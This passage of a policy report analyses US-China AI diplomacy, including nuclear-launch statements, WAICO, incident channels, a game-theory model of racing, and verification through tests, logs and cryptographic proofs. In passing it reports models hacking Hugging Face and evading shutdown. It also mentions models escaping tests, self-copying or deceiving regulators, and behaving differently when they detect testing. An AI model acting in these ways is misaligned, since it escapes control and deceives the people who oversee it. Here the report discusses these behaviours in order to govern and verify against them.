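China therefore probably objected in Seoul for reasons other than human control of nuclear launches as such. Beijing may have preferred to make the promise directly to Washington, as an agreement between equals. The Seoul text's phrase "all actions" could also cover the systems that detect an attack and advise a leader how to respond, while the statement with Biden covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

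Human control over the decision to launch nuclear weapons does not prevent AI from causing a mistaken launch. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and recommended a counterattack, a president with ten minutes to respond might approve it. A 2025 UN resolution called for human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system, including any AI in it. RSIS points out that every nuclear-armed state either abstained, as China did, or voted against it.

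Neither leader gave up much in Peru by agreeing to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already committed to this in 2022. China had been less explicit in public, so it gave up a little ambiguity. But even a leader with no fear of AI would refuse to let a machine start a nuclear war, if only because launching nuclear weapons is the greatest power a leader has. Neither side can check whether the other is keeping the promise, because nuclear command systems are among the most secret things a government owns.

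The statement shows that China and the United States have a common interest, but it gives little indication of how much China worries about AI more generally. It was still worth making, because if an engineer in either country ever proposes an automatic launch system, officials can point to a written commitment by their own leader.

### The 2026 understanding

Xi and President Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

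Bessent described the agreement in three ways that differ in meaning. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first speaks of "any military decisions", then says AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version could require a person to approve every target. The last would forbid almost nothing that either military plans to do, because a general could order an invasion and leave the rest to drones.

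China's account is even vaguer. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, but the quoted sentence doesn't mention weapons. In 2024 both governments published the same commitment, whereas this time the only detailed description comes from a television interview with Bessent, an American official. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but the Chinese government has not publicly committed to it.

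Nobody has said how the understanding would work, either. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments would still have to decide which actions count as major, how much human participation is enough and how to monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard because a drone that waits for permission looks the same from the outside as one that doesn't, and its owner could switch modes with a software update.

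A human can also be involved without having much control. Liao told VOA that without clear rules about which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred targets in a few minutes has probably examined very few of them. Liao wants both countries to work through concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or worsens a war, which he says they have not yet done.

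The understanding counts slightly against the idea that Beijing talks about AI safety only to get chips. The Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that remote access to them had been curtailed. Xi apparently endorsed human control anyway, but he had used that phrase for years and gave up nothing specific by repeating it.

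### The United States by the same standard

The United States looks less concerned than China, judging by its votes. It supported the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but opposed the 2025 and 2026 ones, along with the two other military AI resolutions of 2025. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* (2026) reports that American and Russian delegates in Geneva removed from a UN draft a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

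American forces are also using AI in war. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of Guardian reporting, the United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza, and the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the military had not passed.

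But outsiders can see more of what the United States does. American forces have fought recently, journalists investigate them, and legislators propose limits in public. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its cleaner battlefield record may reflect a lack of wars more than restraint. Mako writes that China reveals very little about how it reviews new weapons for compliance with the laws of war, and that other major powers are not very different.

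Members of the conventional weapons convention met in Geneva in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and most wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. China expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, Antena 3 reports, while the United States held back from binding rules, though its delegates mentioned that Xi and Trump had discussed human control. Russia led the opposition. The conference eventually settled for a much weaker mandate to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 that may contain no legal obligations, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

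China risked little by being open to a treaty while Russia was blocking progress toward one, and three weeks earlier China had abstained on a resolution calling for negotiations. Even so, its stated position was closer to supporting a treaty than the US position was.

The talks that run to 2028 could provide better evidence of China's motives. China would make a real sacrifice if it agreed to ban weapons that have only one or two of the five characteristics it lists, or let other countries hold it to its own rule that people must be able to stop an autonomous weapon at any time.

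## China's proposals for worldwide AI governance

Chinese diplomats have done much more on civilian AI than in the talks on weapons. Since 2023 China has signed two summit statements, sponsored a UN resolution, published a global initiative and a global action plan, and founded an international organisation in Shanghai. None of these steps requires China to limit a model, test it or let foreigners inspect it. They deal mostly with who gets access to AI and who writes the rules.

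| Step | What it commits China to | Position of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Its own principles; not binding | Not a party |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Studying frontier risks with others; not binding | Signed |
| UN resolution on capacity-building, July 2024 | Helping poorer countries, with no fixed amount | Joined the consensus |
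| Paris statement, February 2025 | General principles for inclusive AI; not binding | Refused to sign |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | A programme of work; not binding | Published a rival plan |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July 2026 | Annual dues and other duties of membership, once the treaty is in force | Invited; has not joined |

### Summits, a resolution and two plans

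Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative is a short list of principles. Some concern safety, such as testing AI according to its risk, and others concern power. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, highlights two principles about power: respect for national sovereignty, and AI as a global public good developed under the UN. China also opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies, which is plainly a complaint about American policy. It backed UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

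At Bletchley two weeks later, China and the other signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In a smaller session, a group of governments that included the United States also agreed on a plan to test companies' models before release. Britain invited only like-minded countries to that session, so China's absence doesn't show that it rejected the plan.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, however, China didn't sign a pledge by the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe. Some of China's leading experts have since endorsed the idea. Nine months after the summit, CnAISDA, the Chinese safety network, called in its founding document for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, AI Frontiers reported.

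The UN resolution of July 2024 was a diplomatic success for China, since the General Assembly adopted it by consensus. Basu (2026) writes in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that it connects AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia lead a group of eighty countries and UN bodies that runs seminars on building AI skills. China and the United States could still agree at the UN when neither had to give anything up. The American government supported the July resolution, and China had joined the consensus on an American resolution about safe and trustworthy AI that March.

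At the Paris AI summit, China signed the joint statement. The United States refused, and its vice president, JD Vance, treated worries about safety as a hindrance to winning the AI race. But China's signature is poor evidence that it is concerned about catastrophe, because the statement had little to do with catastrophic risk. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text didn't address national security enough.

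Premier Li Qiang presented the Action Plan in Shanghai that July. Only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Under that point, China proposes risk assessments, sharing information about threats, and joint work on emergency response. The topics of the other points include infrastructure, data, energy use and technical standards. Li proposed WAICO in the same speech.

### WAICO's members, powers and money

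Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, signed WAICO's founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more had joined by August, including Iran and Vietnam, and by November China counted 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country signed. India hasn't signed either.

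Most of these countries have so far only signed the treaty, which needs three ratifications to take effect. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China was the first to ratify it, and the Russian government accepted it later that month. The Russian business site Klerk, in *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force. That may be a mix-up, since Russia's own decree took effect the same day and no third country seems to have announced a ratification. WAICO was still preparing for full operation in November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

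Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, goes through the treaty article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its two organs are a Council of member states, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. If all 38 countries ratify, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 of those 26 could pass a decision. China has no formal veto under these rules, although it hosts the headquarters and is managing the preparations.

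The members' main tasks will be to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. Addressing AI's risks "collectively" is one of the organisation's four purposes, but none of the six functions that Magliveras lists is mainly about safety, and none involves inspecting laboratories, testing models or punishing members. He thinks WAICO could one day produce binding rules, and its power to coordinate "governance rules" leaves room for that.

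Members will pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes. WAICO can also earn money from joint projects and accept donations from other governments, companies and individuals. The Council must approve donations, which may not distort the organisation's aims. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the body that coordinates standards for its products. WAICO has not published a budget.

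Chinese agencies issued two other documents around the time of the launch. The CAC's initiative on the global governance of AI agents has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". In its AI Development Cooperation Action Plan, the NDRC promises "global public scientific goods" for the Global South (a loose term for the world's poorer and formerly colonised countries), but neither this phrase nor the CAC's limits anyone's AI.

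### A voice for poorer countries

The generous reading is that China is offering most countries a say they lack over a technology that a few companies in two countries control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," he said the next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks Washington is inclined to dismiss China's language about diversity and equality. Nearly all countries lack frontier laboratories, however, and she thinks the language probably carries more weight there.

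China also offers practical benefits. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, along with cooperation centres for regional groups such as the African Union, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. That is only 1,000 places a year, or about 27 for each of WAICO's other 37 signatories if they took them all. Cheap Chinese models that members can run on their own computers are probably worth far more to them.

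Members don't have to choose a side to get these benefits. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 member countries plus the EU, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The partnership is linked to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had used Chinese AI and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing Beijing's wider vision. Dozens have since signed the WAICO treaty, but he is probably still right that they want to work with everyone.

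### Influence and customers

In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer describes WAICO as China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese technology. She writes that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations haven't been very successful, but that this offer is more attractive than most. She wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she believed in it. The nine countries that have joined since the ceremony don't really meet that test, because they include no major Western economy and no country with a frontier laboratory.

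Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments before taking those positions to the UN. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that few countries would listen to China on AI governance if its models weren't popular, and that the spread of those models strengthens its bid to set rules.

Costigan is nonetheless sceptical of China's promises. She gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model from its own government's data and its ethnic minorities' languages to depend less on China. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing welcoming that project, as it would if it meant what it says about cultural diversity.

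Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), doubts that WAICO is mainly about writing norms. It seems to her to bring together what China already does with these countries one by one, and she expects Chinese standards to spread more through the technology than through documents. In the same collection, the economist Alicia García Herrero says that free models earn their makers very little. If so, China would mostly gain influence, and perhaps later sales of cloud services and equipment.

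### What the texts ask of China

The texts are more consistent with China having founded WAICO to gain influence than to make AI safe. They are also consistent with a sincere wish to help poorer countries. They don't commit China to giving up anything for the sake of safety.

Even the promise of access partly serves China's own interests. WAICO's members are to create a "non-discriminatory environment" for AI, and Xi used his speech at the launch to criticise restrictions on exports of advanced chips. China would gain more than anyone if those restrictions were lifted. Chatham House notes that Chinese officials have reportedly discussed limits on foreign downloads of Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. If officials impose them, WAICO's members will lose much of what attracted them to the organisation.

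The emphasis on sovereignty could hinder safety. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 writes in the CEIAS collection that in practice it means deferring to each state's control of information. A government that insists on "diverse governance models" can also use that principle as an excuse to refuse inspections of its laboratories.

Still, WAICO's silence on frontier safety is weak evidence that Chinese leaders don't care about it. Almost none of the members could build a dangerous frontier model, so they have little reason to discuss limits on such models. A WAICO rule on frontier testing would therefore burden Chinese companies almost exclusively, which would make a Chinese proposal for one a credible sign of concern.

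### What a safety agreement could build on

China says the UN should play the main role in governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in September 2026, according to ETV Bharat. The UN now has two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. In February the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. Magliveras points out that neither body can make binding law. The panel could still give governments a shared account of the dangers, which they would need before agreeing on thresholds.

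The UN suits China, which can count on many friendly votes there. Basu thinks Beijing increasingly believes it can control the organisation. American suspicion of the UN therefore has some basis, but if Washington stays away, China has more room to shape what the UN does. According to Basu, the Trump administration's AI plan offers other countries little on governance beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

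The G20, a group of large economies, may be a better place to start, because it includes China, the United States and most of the other countries that matter in AI. Britain chairs it in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. China could accept human oversight at once, since Xi has called for it for years. Disclosure and independent checks would be new commitments, so China's response to them will be better evidence of whether its concern is genuine than its response to the rest.

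Incident reporting looks like the most promising of these. China's Action Plan already includes sharing information about threats, and a government wouldn't have to hand over a model to report that it had escaped from a test. Companies would find such reports embarrassing, and security services might object to them. The G20 works by consensus and its declarations aren't binding, so the compact would probably begin as a voluntary commitment.

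WAICO could later help with technical standards. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If WAICO's members insisted on better safeguards in the models they adopt, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to provide them. The treaty covers only civilian AI, so these standards would not apply to military laboratories.

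The United States seems unlikely to join Waico. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited it to do so in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, and China has reportedly invited the European Commission as well. China risked little with these invitations, because it could expect Washington to refuse and would gain a great deal if Washington accepted.

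### Outside inspection

China has not accepted outside inspection of its AI laboratories in any of these documents, and neither has the United States. American companies have let Britain's AI Security Institute test some models before release, but they did so voluntarily and could stop. The institute also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. Foreigners can examine many of China's best models this way without Beijing's permission, but only after release. They can't see how a company trained its models or what it is running internally.

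Western governments have their own binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, but according to Magliveras, no country had ratified it by August 2026. China and the United States both admit international inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither rejects inspection in principle.

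## Whether the concern can support an agreement with the United States

China and the United States could make an agreement about AI without trusting each other's motives, but those motives affect what kind of agreement would last. A simple two-player example shows why.

Suppose each government either holds back on the most dangerous kinds of AI or races ahead, and scores the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The scores here are invented. A government that mostly fears AI would give its top score to both sides holding back, but one that mostly wants to win would rather race ahead while the other side holds back.

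| Outcome | Score if the government mostly fears AI | Score if it mostly wants to win |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

Even the fearful government won't always hold back, because holding back alone is its worst outcome. If it thinks the other side will hold back with probability p, its choices are worth

holding back: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

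racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

For a government that fears AI risk, holding back is worthwhile if the probability p that its rival will also hold back is at least one half. If the government also dreads domination by its rival, so that holding back alone scores −10 instead of 1, p has to be at least 12/13, or about 92 percent.

If p is the probability that the other side holds back, then for a government that wants to win, holding back is worth 1 + 2p and racing is worth 2 + 2p. Racing is better by 1 whatever the other side does, so reassurance that the other side will hold back can't change this government's mind.

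Sincerity therefore changes what talks can achieve. Two governments that fear AI might stop racing once each was confident enough that the other would hold back. Governments that want to win need enforcement, and the simplest kind is a threat to start racing again. Suppose both have agreed to hold back, and a government that cheats is caught in time with probability q. It scores 2 if caught, because both sides then race, and 4 if not. Cheating is worth 4 − 2q on average and keeping the agreement is worth 3, so keeping it is better if q is more than one half. If undetected cheating were worth 10, q would have to be more than 7/8. Someone who believes that the first country to build superhuman AI will dominate the world should therefore want checks that catch nearly all cheating in time.

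The two governments may also differ in their motives. If China feared AI and the United States wanted to win, the United States would race unless an agreement was enforced, and China would then do better to race too. Outsiders might wrongly conclude that neither country was afraid.

Those two governments could still reach an agreement if they had a good enough way to catch cheating, because both prefer mutual restraint to a race. An agreement needs this overlap of interests, but it doesn't need shared motives. The overlap can also vary by subject. For example, a government that wants to build better models than its rival may still want to keep AI from helping terrorists.

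### From Geneva to New York

The two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi and President Biden met in California. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the meeting with two American officials, from the State Department and the National Security Council. China supported the UN as the main channel for governing AI and took "a firm stance" against American restrictions. The Diplomat reported that the Americans raised China's possible misuse of AI. On the day of the talks, Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese electric vehicles and other goods.

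The two governments held no second round of talks under Biden. In May 2026, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to hold a formal dialogue on AI, which China's foreign ministry confirmed the following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Researchers at Fudan University asked in *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) whether the two sides could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management, but the results so far have been mostly procedural.

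The talks took another four months to arrange. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI, and that it wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussions.

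Beijing treated the AI talks as part of the trade negotiations. Its Commerce Ministry called them the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks only in its last sentence.

An advantage of this arrangement is that ministries would probably have to act on a promise He Lifeng made, because he is far more senior than Yang and has influence over the NDRC, the planning agency that coordinates Chinese AI policy. But the same negotiators also bargain over tariffs and minerals, which makes it easy to trade safety for something else. Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests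 that week.

McGuire complained that the Chinese used the Geneva talks to attack the chip controls. In New York, China accepted an AI agenda that left out the controls. This is only slight evidence against his view of Beijing's motives, since Chinese negotiators could raise chips in the trade talks on the same day.

### The incident channel

Four days later Xi visited the White House. The two countries established a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of super intelligence, Trump's name for all AI, and promised another exchange by November. They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the White House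 didn't define an incident or explain what each side would have to tell the other.

The Americans also limited the dialogue, agreeing to talk about risks but not to accept new rules. Trump posted that morning that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, though Xi called for human control of AI a few hours later. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

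An incident channel could still be useful. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, during the summer of 2026. If they had hacked a Chinese power company instead, Chinese security officials would have seen an attack from American systems and might have suspected the American government. A quick call from Washington could have stopped them from retaliating. A government would want that call whether it feared AI or only wanted to win.

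A government that uses the channel to report an escaped model reveals what the model can do and how badly its developer contained it. A government could also order a cyberattack and blame a runaway agent, so the country receiving the call would need records to check the story. The channel works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

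Bessent gave more detail on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit. He said one purpose of the dialogue was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later, officials still hadn't disclosed who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

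The Chinese state newspaper China Daily responded to Bessent's plans in an editorial on 12 November. It backed dialogue as a way to manage risk, but called it contradictory for Washington to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

### Shenzhen and the missing meeting

On 16 November, before the next summit, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions. Overseas data centres serving customers in China would have to identify the end users before getting access to advanced American chips. Bessent had pushed for the rule for months, according to the L.A. Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). That same week, Bessent was due to meet He Lifeng in Shenzhen to discuss safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and the emergency channel. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington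 think tank, inferred that Bessent wanted to work with Beijing on AI risks but wouldn't give up chip controls to do it.

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but China's official account of Xi and Trump's meeting on 19 November still included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chinese interest in AI talks therefore survived the new restrictions, as a genuine interest would. But the economist Alicia García Herrero gave another explanation in the same report, saying that Beijing needed to stop the spiral of new export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option. Agreeing to talk about AI helps Xi stay on good terms with Trump and requires little of China.

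Trump had previously argued that regulation would help China win, but on 20 November he said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He didn't explain what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The most specific result of the trip was the unwritten understanding on military decisions that Bessent described that day.

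The formal exchange promised for November was to come next, and the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed the date as the 27th. By 5 December, neither government seemed to have published an account of it. Xinhua had reported on the September talks by the next morning, so a week without one suggests that the meeting was delayed, or that it was held quietly and produced little to announce.

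There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. Neither government has announced a message, a test call or the names of the offices at each end. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, during the G20 summit, according to Sky News Arabia. They could make real progress there just by agreeing on what counts as an incident and which office on each side answers calls.

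### Subjects both governments could accept

Chinese and American domestic documents describe many of the same dangers. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policies, company white papers and model reports in their original languages. It labelled each relevant passage by the risk described and the kind of governance proposed, then graded the overlap between the countries as strong, moderate or weak. The overlap was at least moderate on every major category of risk except privacy. One area of strong overlap was the worry that users can't find out enough about the AI systems they use.

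Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. This makes the overlap harder to dismiss as diplomacy, at least on the Chinese side. The American side of the comparison is more out of date, because they collected the documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded.

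China and the United States don't need an agreement on every worry they share. Both dislike opaque algorithms, for example, but each can deal with its own without the other's help. The best subjects for an agreement are those where one country's failure could hurt the other.

| Subject | Why each country needs the other | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist misuse | A pathogen made with either country's AI could reach both | Nobody can recall open-weight models |
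| Cyber incidents | An escaped agent could look like a deliberate attack | Both governments use hacking themselves |
| Testing methods | Each country's models can cause harm in the other | Test results reveal what a model can do |
| Loss of control | A runaway system might not stay in one country | Strong limits would slow the race |

**Terrorist misuse** is probably the easiest area for agreement. Analysts told ABC News that AI-assisted terrorism could endanger both countries, and China's official catalogue of AI risks already includes it. At the UN Security Council in September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed starting with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Under his proposal, Roytburg reports, governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments and, after that, build a global alert system.

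A ban on governments making biological weapons with AI would add little, because both countries have already renounced such weapons by treaty. It would be more useful for each government to require its own companies to test whether their models could help a terrorist make them, and to block the release of models that could. A government has reason to do this even if the other doesn't, since its own people would be among the victims. China has no binding rule of this kind yet.

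**Cyber incidents** can be accidents or attacks, and only accidents are a promising subject for an agreement for now. China's security minister warns about American models, and The Straits Times reports that Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Neither government is likely to stop hacking the other. They could still report AI agents that escape, and perhaps share technical details that help victims remove them. Because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, the two sides would have to specify in writing whether they meant accidents (safety) or attacks (security).

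Both countries already have people working on testing methods, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory uses British software. The two sides could compare how they measure deception or hacking ability without handing over a model. They would have to be careful about exchanging test questions, because a developer who has them can train a model to pass.

Loss of control may be the most important subject. Chinese and Western scientists have gone further on it than their governments, at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a statement from one of these meetings, in Beijing, that set red lines against AI copying itself or deceiving regulators. The governments could begin by exchanging findings on how models have avoided shutdown. Making one country's AI easier to shut down doesn't weaken the other country, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated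 on preventing accidental nuclear detonations for a similar reason.

Limits on development are much harder. If both governments agreed not to build systems that improve themselves without human direction, each would worry that the other was building them in secret and would gain a decisive lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they see in AI for global competition makes it very difficult for them to take "aggressive action" together.

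Governments with different aims can also trade. The Diplomat suggested in 2024 that China might get better chips by committing credibly to AI safety, and could use the extra computing power to test its models. In principle, this would suit both countries if China wanted chips and the United States wanted safety. But the same chips can train more capable models, so Washington would have to monitor how Chinese companies used them. American officials also told the L.A. Times that export controls were not up for negotiation. For now, a safety agreement that depends on chips probably won't happen.

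### How each side could check the other

Agreements on most of these subjects eventually need a way for each side to verify that the other is keeping its commitments. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University proposed such a system in August 2026 and argues against waiting for political trust. Dong points to the Cold War, when governments checked arms agreements with seismic monitors, satellite images and on-site inspections.

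The proposal has three main parts:

1. **Repeatable tests.** Before a model's release, independent testers check whether it can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge, or deceive and manipulate people. Another team can run the same tests and compare the results.
2. **Tamper-evident records.** After release, the system records which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, in a form that nobody can quietly change. The developer isn't the only one who keeps the records.
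3. **Cryptographic proof.** The developer proves to an outsider that something happened, such as a test, without revealing the model's weights or training data.

In a tamper-evident log, each entry has a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes Monday's entry, every later fingerprint changes too. An inspector who already has Friday's fingerprint can then tell that someone has altered the log, even without having seen all of it.

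Cryptographic proofs could also let American inspectors check a Chinese model's test results without having the model. The Chinese company would give the inspectors a fingerprint of the model's weights, which could not be used to rebuild the model. It would then run an agreed test and produce a mathematical proof that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers.

Dong's proposal would ease American suspicion that Chinese requests for access are really attempts to get technology, and Chinese suspicion that American inspectors want the same. Dong fairly describes both sides' complaints, saying that Beijing can't separate a testing system built around American companies' closed models from those companies' interests, and that Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that outsiders can't verify. The second point is a notable concession from a scholar at a leading Chinese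 university, but China's government has not adopted the proposal.

Dong also acknowledges the limits of verification. Models are opaque, developers update them quickly, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A single certificate would therefore offer little assurance, and the checks would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Inspectors would have to assume that the other side was trying to evade them. Even with verification, governments would still argue about which abilities to restrict, where to draw the red lines and whose data to use in the tests.

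Secret systems are a harder problem because even a perfect log covers only the computers that keep it. A government or company could train another model on computers that keep no log. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know roughly where all the advanced chips are and what they are being used for. The American rule of 16 November shows that a government can make data centre operators report who uses their chips, but Washington wrote it to keep chips away from China. An agreement would need a mutual version, in which American operators also answered questions from China, and neither government has offered one.

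Open-weight models create another gap, because the developer's records don't cover downloaded copies. For these models, an agreement would have to rely mostly on tests done before release.

The two-player example helps show how good the checks must be. Tests and logs that catch most violations might be enough for an agreement on incident reports, because a government gains little by cheating on one, but they would not be enough for a limit on self-improving AI if either side thought a few months of secret work could win the race. Even reliable inspectors would be no use if they caught the violation only after the cheating side had won.

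### Two precedents

China and the United States have already tried one agreement of this kind. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama pledged that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, because neither government intended to give it up. They also agreed to hold regular talks on cybercrime and set up a hotline.

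The Americans wanted to protect their companies, while Xi probably wanted to avoid the sanctions that Washington had been threatening for months. The year before, American prosecutors had also charged five Chinese military officers with hacking.

The pledge seems to have worked for a while. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese. But it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the criminal charges and Xi's reorganisation of the military may explain much of it. By late 2018 relations had worsened, and American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with stealing business secrets for years on behalf of the Ministry of State Security.

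The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, did much worse. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped negotiate the ban, then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia admitted the truth only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and scientists from the programme had defected.

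The Soviet case shows the risk of relying on a shared fear. Soviet leaders had good reason to fear an epidemic, but they built biological weapons anyway. One reason may be that many Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to prove that it was keeping its promise, so the lack of inspections hurt it as well.

The two agreements also differed in how easily the United States could detect violations. Commercial hackers leave traces on the computers of the companies they steal from, so American investigators could gather evidence without entering China, and Washington could respond with charges or sanctions. Soviet anthrax production left almost no traces outside closed military sites. Even after the Sverdlovsk leak, American intelligence agencies couldn't prove their suspicions for more than a decade.

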